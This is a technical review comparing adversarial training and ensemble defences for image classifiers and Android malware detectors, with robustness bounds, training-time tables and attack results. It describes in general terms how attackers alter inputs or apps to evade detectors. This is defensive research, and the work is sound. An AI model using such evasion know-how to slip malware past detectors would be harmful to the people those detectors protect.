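$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs, B is the largest gradient either can have, and S is the highest gradient similarity anywhere. ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label before the attack. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive, so the allowed alteration ε must be small.

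Put ξ_F = ξ_G = 0.05, ℓ_min = 2, ε = 0.5 and B = 1. The values are invented, but they show the relative weight of the two properties:

| Gradient similarity S | Smoothness β | Limit on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1 | 13% |
| 0 (right angles) | 1 | 11% |
| 0 (right angles) | 4 | 68% |
| 0 (right angles) | 5 | none |

Perpendicular gradients do little to reduce transfer if the models are not smooth, because two models can have perpendicular gradients at almost every input and still have decision boundaries so close together that one alteration crosses both. A companion theorem gives a lower limit on transfer that rises with gradient similarity. The upper and lower limits are closer together for smoother models, so gradient similarity predicts transfer better.

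The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, support the emphasis on smoothness. Under a 50-step PGD attack with ε = 0.01, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had a robust accuracy of 0%, compared with 50.5% for one trained for both dissimilar gradients and smoothness. The latter's accuracy fell to 15.1% at ε = 0.02. That decline is consistent with a theory that covers only small alterations, but it does not test the theorem, because the theorem's quantities are worst cases over all inputs. A single input that one model nearly misclassifies makes ℓ_min small and can void the bound.

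*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) cautions that low transfer also doesn't establish how robust the combination is. One reason is that an average can fail when only one member does. With a threshold of 0.5, if detector A scores a malicious file at 0.10 and detector B scores it at 0.85, B catches it, but the average is 0.475 and the file passes.

### Two averaged networks against one

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, prove an actual gain, under narrower conditions. Their theory, which underlies the ensemble training method iGAT, starts from a side effect of adversarial training. Such training flattens the loss, so a model's scores change slowly between neighbouring inputs. This makes it harder to separate what Deng and Mu call ambiguous pairs, which are inputs that are close together but have different labels, such as a malicious app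 and a harmless one with nearly the same features.

They then assume that each classifier tends to be confident when right and only mildly wrong otherwise. Two invented detectors show why averaging helps in that case. The scores are for "malicious", with a threshold of 0.5:

| Input | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious app | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Similar harmless app | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

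Detector 1 wrongly flags the harmless app and Detector 2 misses the malicious one, but their average gets both right. If both detectors had made the same mistake, averaging would not have corrected it.

By the theorem, an ensemble of two networks, combined by averaging or by taking the higher score for each class, has a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than one network. The theorem requires bounded curvature of the loss, bounds on a quantity computed from the network's weights, and small scores for classes other than the two in contention. The pattern of confident successes and mild failures must also occur with a probability of at least 42.5%, a figure obtained by solving an inequality in the proof.

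The result does not quantify the improvement, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether doubling the training time is worthwhile. It compares averages over possible networks, so a particular pair can still do worse than a particular single network. It also counts errors on a fixed set of difficult inputs, with no attacker searching for the ensemble's worst case. Deng and Mu acknowledge that they have proved it only for ensembles of two multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, and say they are working on larger ensembles. Li and Li's detectors use networks of this type, but it is unknown whether they meet the other conditions.

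Learning theory offers a different argument for combining models. *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) concerns classes of models of limited complexity. "Improperly" means that the learner may have to return a predictor from outside the class, such as a vote among its models. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) continues this work with bagging, which trains members on random samples of the data and combines them. Sample complexity is the number of examples a method needs, and a method that needs few can still take a long time to train.

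### Randomized ensembles and an overstated gain

A randomized ensemble draws one member at random for each input, so it takes no more compute to run than a single model, and the attacker cannot know which member will be used. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that some randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

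Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this kind of attack works poorly against randomized ensembles. It follows the average of the members' losses and can settle on an alteration that fools none of them, even when a successful one exists. To test two-member ensembles built by Pinot and colleagues' method, they used an attack designed for randomized ensembles. The table gives robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks on four image datasets, with ε = 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest.

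| Images | One adversarially trained model | Randomized ensemble, standard attack | Randomized ensemble, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the tailored attack turned the ensemble's apparent 15-point gain over the single model into a 5-point loss. In all 16 combinations of network, image set and type of limit reported for this method, the attack lowered the ensemble's measured accuracy by 4 to 20 points and left it below the single model's.

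Dbouk and Shanbhag also made a randomized ensemble from three members trained with DVERGE, the method that gives members different weaknesses. Each member correctly classified about 87% of the images altered to fool another member, but the members could still be fooled together. With ε = 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 14.9% under the tailored attack, compared with 43.4% under the standard attack.

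A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when randomizing between two models helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of inputs on which some allowed alteration fools each model. Let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either model but no single alteration fools both. Randomizing beats the better model if and only if

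$$q > |r_1-r_2|$$

The best choice is then to use each model half the time, which gives an error of (r₁ + r₂ − q)/2. With r₁ = 0.50, r₂ = 0.60 and q = 0.20, the error is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the first model alone. With q = 0.05, the error would be 0.525, so the developer would do better with the first model alone. In practice, q is hard to make large because alterations that fool one model often fool the other.

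The theorem holds for any two classifiers and any closed and bounded set of alterations, so it is not restricted to images. It implies that the ensemble's error is at least half the worse model's error or all of the better model's error, whichever is smaller. In Pinot and colleagues' method, the second model has no robustness of its own (r₂ = 1). On CIFAR-10, the single model's 45.7% accuracy puts r₁ at 0.543 or more, so the ensemble's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Both the 61.1% measured with the standard attack and the 55% originally reported are above that limit.

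The same 2023 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag introduces BARRE, a method for training randomized ensembles. It reports robustness comparable to that of adversarial training and of MRBoost, an ensemble that runs all its members, at a fraction of the computation. It also reports that MRBoost is more robust than one adversarially trained network of the same design but takes about four times the computation. On CIFAR-10, a larger single network, trained adversarially, matched MRBoost in both robustness and computation. None of the theorems above compares an ensemble with a larger single model, although a developer with three times the computing budget could choose either.

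## Timed experiments on image classifiers

Experiments can compare an ensemble with another use of the same computing time, which the theorems do not do. Most of the published timings come from image classifiers, because several groups have trained the same small networks on the same pictures. None of the classifiers below is a detector. The calculations of computing time also apply to detectors trained with gradient attacks, but the robustness figures may not.

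### Borrowed attacks on ImageNet

By 2017, attempts to scale many-step adversarial training to ImageNet had failed, so adversarial training on ImageNet relied on one-step attacks. A group led by Alexey Kurakin trained Inception v3 with Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that pushes an image towards the class with the lowest score. Many-step attacks still fooled the network, but they rarely transferred from one model to another. Kurakin's group concluded that the network would withstand attackers who had no access to it.

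Tramèr and colleagues, who included Kurakin, found that it did not. Step-LL alterations computed on the network itself, with ε = 16/256, gave an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave 36.3%. An attacker therefore did better without access to the network than with it, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The group then added a small random step before computing the gradient. The new attack still needed only one gradient, but it raised the error rate to 64.8%. A two-step attack reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

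Their remedy was fixed-source training, with one source drawn at random for each batch. One run used two undefended outside networks and another used three. They tested the resulting networks with 20 transfer attacks, computing five kinds of attack on each of three networks not used in training and on those three combined. The table gives error rates, with the highest of the 20 in the last column.

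| Network | Training | Unaltered images | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Fixed-source, two outside models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Fixed-source, three outside models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
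| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Fixed-source, two outside models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The worst transfer attack raises the error rate above its level on unaltered images by 18.8 points for the one-step network, 10.4 with two outside models and 9.2 with three. Using two outside models therefore removed nearly half of that increase. Adding a third reduced the total error under attack by only 0.6 points, which is less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images (about 0.9 points either way).

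The third outside model also made the network much weaker against one-step white-box attacks. Adding it reduced the share of altered images that came from the network's own gradients from a third to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from decoupling the attack from the model being trained, and that more diverse attacks added little.

Their measurements of gradient masking fit this conclusion. On an undefended Inception v3, a one-step attack produced 19% as much loss as a many-step attack. The figure was only 7% on Kurakin's network, and 13% and 18% on the two fixed-source networks. Training on borrowed alterations thus reversed at least half of the masking.

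Training ran on 50 machines and needed about 50% more computation than Kurakin's network, because it took 280 epochs instead of 187. Using stored alterations from two outside models would have cut the work per batch from about 1.5 passes to 1.17, leaving the total only about 17% above that of Kurakin's run. The third model added little benefit but wasted little computing time, since only one source is active in each batch.

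The gain was limited to transfer attacks. The fixed-source networks did no better than Kurakin's against white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step. Tramèr and colleagues did not test attackers who query a model repeatedly and use its answers to adjust their alterations, which is a realistic way to attack a detector sold as a product or offered online.

The NIPS 2017 contest on defences, a public competition, was a tougher test of the method. The fixed-source Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round, classifying 95.3% of attacked images correctly. The images were deliberately easy, and it classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack. Its makers then released it, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The winner of that round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best worst-case accuracy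 was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the released network. An attacker who can choose a method will choose one that works, so worst-case accuracy is a better guide for a detector than average accuracy.

### Two networks trained as one

Grefenstette and colleagues compared three ways to use twice the computation on a robust classifier. They trained Wide ResNets, which are large image networks, on CIFAR-10 with a 7-step attack and ε = 8/255. Each update used both clean and altered images, so one network took 9 passes per batch and a pair took 18. They tested every adversarially trained model in the table against two white-box attacks of 500 steps each.

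| Model | Relative size | Accuracy under iterated FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 46% | 44% |
| One wider network | about 2 | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately and then averaged | 2 | 49% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained as one | 2 | 55% | 52% |

Joint training takes no more passes than training the two networks separately, yet under PGD the jointly trained pair was 5 points more accurate than either the separately trained pair or the wider network. On unaltered images, the jointly trained pair scored 87%, the wider network 85% and the single network 84%. For a team that has already decided to train and run two networks, attacking them together seems to improve accuracy without adding passes.

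Adversarial training was essential. In one test, two undefended networks combined by averaging seemed partly robust, with 38% accuracy under a 20-step attack, but accuracy fell to 2% when the attack ran for 500 steps.

The case for ensembles larger than two networks is weak. Training four networks jointly takes 36 passes per batch, twice as many as training two, but both ensembles scored 52% under a 20-step PGD attack. The four-network ensemble scored slightly higher on unaltered images, at 88%.

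*DVERGE* makes a similar comparison with much smaller networks, ResNet-20s, trained jointly with a 10-step attack. It tested them at ε = 0.03, close to 8/255.

| Members | Passes per batch | White-box accuracy | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 48.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 55 | 48.5% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 88 | 48.9% | 74.9% |

Going from three to eight members multiplied the work by 2.7 and added 0.7 points under white-box attack, too small a difference to trust on 1,000 test images. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, but in both, most of the benefit of plain joint training came from the first two or three members.

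The 5-point lead is also uncertain. When Grefenstette and colleagues tested the four-member ensemble with a stronger attack, which avoided a step in the output calculation that can weaken gradients, accuracy fell to 49.7%. If the pair lost as much under the same attack, its lead over the wider network would shrink, though the wider network might lose accuracy too. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found no such advantage for the ensemble method MRBoost, which a larger single network matched in both robustness and computation. One experiment on one image dataset can't show which use of the budget is better in general.

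Jointly trained members are less accurate alone than as an ensemble. In the four-member ensemble, their separate accuracies ranged from 49.0% to 79.1% on unaltered images and from 23.7% to 43.9% under attack, compared with 87.6% and 49.7% for the ensemble. A developer who trains four members together therefore can't expect to save time later by running only one without losing accuracy. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that the ensemble does better because each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so has more influence on the average there. They did not test this explanation, but it resembles the pattern that Deng and Mu's theorem assumes.

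### Four ways to make members differ

Because extra members bring little benefit, some developers train the members to have different weaknesses instead of making each one robust. An alteration that fools one member is then unlikely to fool the rest. The comparisons mostly cover four methods, which differ mainly in the property they try to vary across members.

**ADP** trains the ensemble's members to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Suppose three members each assign "cat" a 70% probability for a picture of a cat. ADP rewards them for distributing the other 30% differently, with one favouring "dog", another "truck" and another "frog". It measures this difference by the volume that their vectors of wrong-class scores span. ADP adds little computation because it doesn't generate adversarial examples during training.

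A detector with two classes, such as malicious and benign, cannot use ADP without changes. Each input has only one wrong class, so two or more members cannot differ in how they distribute their remaining probability. The volume is therefore always zero, and its logarithm, which ADP includes in the training loss, is undefined. A classifier that sorts malware into many families could use ADP.

**GAL** computes the gradient of each member's loss with respect to the input and penalises pairs of gradients that point in similar directions. It works with any number of classes, but takes more time than ADP because training has to differentiate the gradients themselves. GAL also does not make the members smooth, and without smoothness, gradients that point in different directions give little protection.

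**DVERGE** separates the features that members rely on. With a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, one round works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network at random.
2. For each member, search near the cat picture for an altered version that produces almost the same activity in that layer as the truck does. The result still looks like a cat, but the member processes it like a truck.
3. Train every other member to classify that altered picture as a cat.
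4. Repeat with new pictures, changing the layer after each epoch.

The search takes 10 gradient steps, so DVERGE needs about as much computation as an inner attack. A member never trains on alterations aimed at itself and can keep its own weakness, as long as the others do not share it. The equivalent for malware would be to alter a malicious program until one member processes it like a particular harmless program, and then train the other members to flag it.

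**TRS** separates the members' gradients and also makes the members smoother. In GAL, the ideal pair of gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which would make the two members contradict each other. In TRS, the ideal is a right angle. To make the members smoother, TRS runs a 6-step search around each image for the place where their gradients are largest, and trains the members to make them smaller there. Every step of the search differentiates a gradient, and TRS repeats the search for each pair of members.

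### The training times

*DVERGE* and *TRS* both report training times for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. *DVERGE* gives hours for 200 epochs on one Titan Xp graphics processor. *TRS* gives seconds per epoch on one RTX 2080, ranging from 33 for ADP to 1,292 for TRS. The table converts the *TRS* figures to hours for 200 epochs.

| Training method | Hours in *DVERGE* | Hours in *TRS* |
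|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | – |
| ADP | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| GAL | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| DVERGE | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| Joint adversarial training, 10 steps | 11.5 | – |
| TRS | – | 71.8 |

Joint adversarial training took 11.5 times as long as ordinary training of the same ensemble, close to the 11 predicted by counting K + 1 passes. Rounding could explain the difference, since "1.0 hour" could mean anything from 57 to 63 minutes. The close match is a little surprising because Gupta and colleagues measured much lower ratios for a 10-step attack. The ratio would return to about 11 if the software computed weight gradients during attack steps, where they are not needed. Very small networks like ResNet-20 can also spend much of each step on fixed overheads that do not shrink with the amount of arithmetic.

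DVERGE was slightly faster than adversarial training because its search usually stops at an intermediate layer instead of running through the whole network. This advantage may not hold in practice, because DVERGE starts from an ensemble that has already had ordinary training. If its 10.5 hours exclude that training, the total is 11.5 hours.

The two groups' timings agree well on ADP and GAL but differ by a factor of almost two on DVERGE. Hardware probably doesn't explain the gap, since the other two methods ran at similar speeds on both processors. Differences in the code or settings are more plausible.

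If the two processors are about equally fast, as the figures for ADP and GAL suggest, TRS took roughly six times as long as joint adversarial training. It was by far the slowest of the methods timed in the paper, although *TRS* describes it as lightweight. On MNIST, whose images are smaller and greyscale, each TRS epoch took 302 seconds, compared with 184 for DVERGE.

DVERGE and TRS need relatively more compute as members are added, because both compare members in pairs. If each search step counts as a full pass, DVERGE with M members and a 10-step search needs 10M passes for the searches and M(M − 1) for the updates, while joint adversarial training needs 11M in total.

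| Members | DVERGE | Joint adversarial training | Pairs for TRS to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| 5 | 70 | 55 | 10 |
| 8 | 136 | 88 | 28 |

Increasing an ensemble from three to eight members multiplies the work of joint adversarial training by 2.7, the work of DVERGE by 3.8 and the number of TRS searches by more than 9. The count overstates the total work for DVERGE because its search often stops early, but the updates still grow with the square of the number of members.

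### What the hours bought

*DVERGE* tested its three-member ensembles on 1,000 images and averaged the results over three training runs. For the transfer test, it used undefended ensembles to compute 30 altered versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the tested ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The white-box test was a 50-step PGD attack from five random starting points.

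| Training method | Hours | Unaltered images | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 2.0 | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 7.5 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 10.5 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Joint adversarial training | 11.5 | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |

ADP took little time but gave no protection at ε = 0.03. GAL took most of the time that adversarial training needs but still failed against the white-box attack. In the last two rows, adversarial training took one hour longer and raised white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 2.2% to 48.2%, and transfer accuracy from 51.0% to 73.2%.

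DVERGE's advantage is that it was 14 points more accurate on unaltered images than adversarial training. A detector scans far more harmless files than malicious ones, so losing that much accuracy could produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. But results on a ten-class image problem are a poor guide to how much accuracy a two-class detector would lose.

DVERGE achieved its immediate aim of reducing how often attacks transfer between ensemble members. Only 3–6% of the alterations that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60–70% under ADP. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% of successful attacks transferred between two of its three members. But an attacker with full access to a DVERGE ensemble can search for an alteration that works on all the members together, and at ε = 0.03 one almost always exists. Low transfer between members is therefore not enough to protect an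 ensemble, as Dbouk and Shanbhag's attacks on randomized DVERGE ensembles also showed.

The transfer scores depend on what the attacker knows. When the attacker trained a separate ensemble with the same defence and used it to compute the alterations, the score for three-member DVERGE fell from 51.0% to 23.8%, and the score for GAL fell from 39.8% to 13.8%. Attackers of security products can copy a defence they have read about, so a transfer score measured only with undefended source models is likely to be too optimistic.

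Unlike plain joint training, DVERGE benefits from additional members. Its transfer accuracy at ε = 0.03 rose from 51.0% with three members to 65.0% with eight, and its white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose from 37.4% to 56.5%. But eight DVERGE members were still less robust than three adversarially trained ones, which scored 73.2% on the transfer test and 69.1% on the white-box test. The eight DVERGE members also needed about four times as many passes, by the count above.

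**TRS** was more robust than DVERGE but still much less robust than adversarial training. At ε = 0.02, its three-member ensemble scored 15.1% under a 50-step white-box PGD attack. *DVERGE* measured 59.2% for joint adversarial training with the same kind of network and attack. These figures come from different papers, but the comparison seems fair because both papers report nearly the same score for the DVERGE method at that ε (10.2% and 10.5%). TRS took about six times as long as adversarial training and reached a quarter of its robust accuracy. Its accuracy on unaltered images was higher, at 86.7% compared with 77.2% for adversarial training.

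Most of the benefit of TRS came from smoothness. An ensemble trained only for smoothness scored 13.8% at ε = 0.02, while the full method scored 15.1%. A developer can smooth a single model too, so only the remaining 1.3 points clearly depended on training several members to differ.

### Combining diversity with adversarial training

A developer could use diversity training alongside adversarial training instead of in place of it. *DVERGE* tested this with its own method. The combined three-member ensemble scored 81.4% on unaltered images, 4 points more than adversarial training alone. Its transfer accuracy at ε = 0.03 was 2 points higher, at 75.3%, but its white-box accuracy, measured against the strongest attacker, was 4 points lower, at 44.1%. The combination takes about twice the work, with 69 passes per batch instead of 33. DVERGE's searches take 30 of these, the inner attack 30 and the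 updates 9.

*DVERGE* attributes the trade-off to limited capacity, since a small network has limited room to learn both features that withstand attack and features that differ from those of the other members. With eight members, the combination reached 85.0% accuracy on unaltered images, but its white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell to 40.8%. The diversity term in the loss grows with the number of members unless the developer reduces its weight, so larger ensembles lost more white-box robustness.

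*TRS* also combined its method with adversarial training. Under white-box PGD, the combination scored 90.7% at ε = 0.01 and 76.6% at ε = 0.02, compared with 88.4% and 76.1% for adversarial training alone. These percentages are higher than ordinary robust accuracy because they count only images that each ensemble had classified correctly before the attack. Adding the *TRS* method, the slowest in the comparison, gained 2.3 points against small alterations and 0.5 points against larger ones.

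Deng and Mu's iGAT also builds on existing ensemble methods. It attacks the whole ensemble, then randomly distributes the altered images among the members, with probabilities that depend on how each member performs. An extra term in the loss corrects the members' worst failures. Deng and Mu report improvements of up to 17% for the methods they tested it with. That is the largest of many results, so developers should not treat it as typical. iGAT also needs attacks on the ensemble, which add to the computation the original method requires.

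### Cutting the cost of diverse ensembles

The simplest way to reduce computation is to shorten the search. On MNIST, *TRS* varied the number of steps used to find the least smooth point near each image. Under a white-box PGD attack with ε = 0.15, the ensemble scored 70.1% with 1 step, 85.1% with 6 and 85.5% with 20. Cutting the search from 20 steps to 6 lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while cutting it to 1 lowered it by 15.4. Even the 1-step version beat DVERGE, which scored 28.8%. MNIST is an easy dataset, so a developer would need to repeat the test on other data before relying on so few steps.

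*DVERGE* suggests another way to shorten training. The rate of transfer between ensemble members fell early, so a short fine-tuning phase might replace the later epochs. If 50 epochs were enough instead of 200, training time would fall from 10.5 hours to about 2.6, but the paper leaves this for future work.

In *Ensemble-in-One* (2021), Cai, Ning and colleagues instead have the members share weights. One large network holds several copies of each layer, and any path that takes one copy of each layer can act as a member. Two copies of each of 20 layers would give about a million paths (2²⁰). Each batch trains only a few of them, using DVERGE's procedure to make them differ.

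The work per batch therefore depends on how many routes are sampled, not on how many exist. Sampling three routes with a 10-step search would take about 36 passes, the same as a three-member DVERGE ensemble. Eight separate members would take 136, so the method saves work compared with larger ensembles. After training, the developer keeps only one route, so the finished model needs one forward pass per input. Cai, Ning and colleagues report that the method balances accuracy and robustness better than adversarial training does under transfer attacks. That claim does not extend to white-box attacks, where DVERGE's approach is weakest.

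### Retests with longer and stronger attacks

Some early results for diverse ensembles were too high because the test attacks ran for too few steps. *TRS* retested four methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01 and increased the number of PGD steps from 50 to 1,000.

| Method | 50 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 35.8% | 35.7% |
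| TRS | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

ADP lost two-thirds of its remaining accuracy. The original evaluations of ADP and GAL used few attack steps and reported much higher robustness. An earlier re-evaluation by another group also found ADP vulnerable once the attack ran long enough to converge. The scores of DVERGE and TRS hardly changed, which makes them more credible.

*DVERGE* found another sign that ADP masks gradients. An eight-member ADP ensemble was right 4.9% of the time under a white-box attack at ε = 0.02, but only 0.4% of the time under transfer attacks.

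Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to prevent such mistakes. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and adjust their step size based on the attack's progress. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. Because the developer doesn't tune anything, scores from different papers are easier to compare if they use the same data and limit. Like PGD, the standard version would need modification to produce valid malware files.

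*CEAT* (2025), a more recent ensemble method, compares methods on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack and reports robust accuracy from 34.7% for GAL to 51.75% for CEAT. GAL's score is hard to reconcile with the 0% that *DVERGE* measured at ε = 0.03 with a weaker attack. The newer comparison probably combined GAL with adversarial training, though a smaller perturbation limit could also explain the difference. If it did include adversarial training, CEAT's 17-point lead is over another method that takes a lot of compute to train.

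Plain adversarial training is a harder baseline to beat. Three jointly trained ResNet-20s scored 48.2% at ε = 0.03 under PGD, and a single network in Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments scored 45.7% at 8/255. CEAT's 51.75% is 4 to 6 points higher, but that difference is only a rough indication of the gain, because AutoAttack would probably lower both baseline figures somewhat and the networks differ from CEAT's. A fair test would train a single larger network for as many passes as the ensemble and run AutoAttack on both.

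## Experiments on malware detectors

Attackers may change a program far more than a photograph, as long as the program still works, so results from image classifiers need to be checked on malware. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, compared twelve attacks and four defences on two collections of Android apps. They found that every defence except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities, added no robustness on one collection and ruined the detector on the other. Li and Li cite two combinations of weak defences that later attacks defeated.

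The attacks also gave different results on the two collections. An attack that adds one feature at a time evaded the undefended detector every time on a small set of 398 apps, but only 33% of the time on Drebin, a widely used collection. A generative network trained to produce evasive files succeeded 77% of the time on the small set and never on Drebin. Robustness on one collection is therefore a poor predictor of robustness on another.

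### Four attacks and five members

Li and Li trained six detectors on Drebin and the same six on a sample from Androzoo, a repository of Android apps. Drebin supplied 5,615 malicious and 42,333 harmless apps, and Androzoo 15,467 and 91,295. Every detector reads a row of 10,000 zeros and ones and uses small networks with two hidden layers of 160 units. They differ in how they were trained:

- one network had no adversarial training;
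- two networks each trained on a single 100-step attack, either PGD with an ℓ∞ step or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each feature;
- one network trained on the worst result of four attacks;
- an ensemble of five networks trained jointly on the worst result of the same four attacks;
- a "diverse" version of that ensemble also trained four members on one attack each and the fifth on unaltered apps.

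The four attacks are Adam and PGD with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps. An ℓ1 step changes only the feature with the largest gradient, an ℓ2 step changes features in proportion to their gradients, and an ℓ∞ step changes every feature by the same amount. The ℓ1 attack runs for 50 steps and the other three for 100 each. Multi-attack training therefore takes 350 attack steps per batch, 3.5 times as many as training on one 100-step attack. Running each step through five ensemble members takes 1,750 passes, 17.5 times as many as training a single model on one 100-step attack. Updating the weights adds only a few more passes.

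Li and Li report no training times, but training takes less computation than one might expect from these numbers. Each network has only about 1.6 million weights and uses each weight once per input, so a pass is quick. Only the malicious apps, which are 12% of the Drebin data, need altering. If the search runs on those alone, 350 steps take about as much arithmetic as 41 passes over the whole batch. Elapsed time falls by less, because the steps still run one after another and a graphics processor handles a small batch inefficiently. The saving would also be smaller in a collection with a larger share of malicious apps. If half the apps were malicious, 350 steps would take as much arithmetic as 175 full passes.

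### One large set of permitted changes

Suppose a developer separates changes to an app into three sets: additions to its manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components), added code, and hidden calls. With four search methods for each set, "max" needs 12 searches per batch.

Li and Li reduce the number of searches by merging the sets of changes. The highest loss in a set is at least as high as the highest loss in any set it contains, so a developer can search the merged set once with each method. In the example, this cuts 12 searches to four, and 1,050 steps to 350. The merged set they use also allows any combination of changes, such as adding a permission and hiding a call in the same app.

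The argument depends on an exact search, but PGD is approximate. In a large set, it can get stuck at a point with a lower loss than it would have found in a small one. Li and Li say only that PGD followed the rule well in preliminary experiments. A merged set also contains feature rows that no working app could have, because some features depend on others. Training on those rows may lower the detector's accuracy to defend against changes that attackers cannot make.

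### Gains from more attacks and more members

Li and Li attacked each detector with 800 malicious test apps. Ten of their 26 attacks use gradients, four are gradient-free, five are standard ways of disguising code, three are mixtures of attacks and four are transfer attacks. An attacker can choose among these, so the table gives each detector's lowest robust accuracy under any of the 26.

| Training | Attack passes per batch | Lowest robust accuracy, Drebin | Lowest robust accuracy, Androzoo |
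|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| One attack, PGD with ℓ∞ step | 100 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| One attack, Adam | 100 | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Four attacks, one network | 350 | 63.1% | 19.1% |
| Four attacks, ensemble | 1,750 | 36.1% | 36.5% |
| Four attacks, diverse ensemble | 1,750 or slightly more | 51.0% | 30.1% |

Multi-attack training used 3.5 times as many attack steps as single-attack training and raised the lowest accuracy by 48 points on Drebin and 17 points on Androzoo over the better single-attack detector. Some of this large gain could come from the longer search, because nobody trained a detector on a single attack for 350 steps.

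The ensemble needed another fivefold increase. It raised the lowest accuracy by 17 points on Androzoo but lowered it by 27 on Drebin. The diverse version raised it by 11 points on Androzoo and lowered it by 12 on Drebin.

Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are robust enough, but their figures for the strongest attacks don't fit this well. The single network trained on four attacks was much more robust on Drebin than on Androzoo, yet the ensemble hurt on Drebin and helped on Androzoo. Members trained jointly may differ from a network trained alone, but a developer who applied the rule using the single network's results would have built the ensemble for the wrong dataset.

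The length of the attack explains part of the loss on Drebin. One of the mixtures runs the four gradient attacks once and keeps the worst result. A stronger version repeats this up to five times, each time starting from the previous result.

| Attack and collection | Four attacks, one network | Ensemble | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, Drebin | 71.1% | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| Five rounds, Drebin | 65.1% | 38.3% | 52.8% |
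| One round, Androzoo | 42.3% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Five rounds, Androzoo | 29.8% | 59.6% | 72.8% |

After one round on Drebin, the ensemble appeared as robust as the single network, and the diverse ensemble appeared better. Over the next four rounds, the single network lost 6 points, the ensemble 33 and the diverse ensemble 27. Testing for only one round would have favored the diverse ensemble on Drebin, even though the single network held up better over five. Early tests of image ensembles had the same weakness.

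Training on several attacks can also leave a detector weaker against one of them than training on that attack alone. On Androzoo, the network trained only on PGD with an ℓ∞ step kept 97.8% accuracy under that attack, compared with 52.4% for the network trained on four attacks. Li and Li suggest that training against several attacks leaves less protection against each one. However, the accuracy of the network trained on one attack fell to 37.9% under ℓ1 steps.

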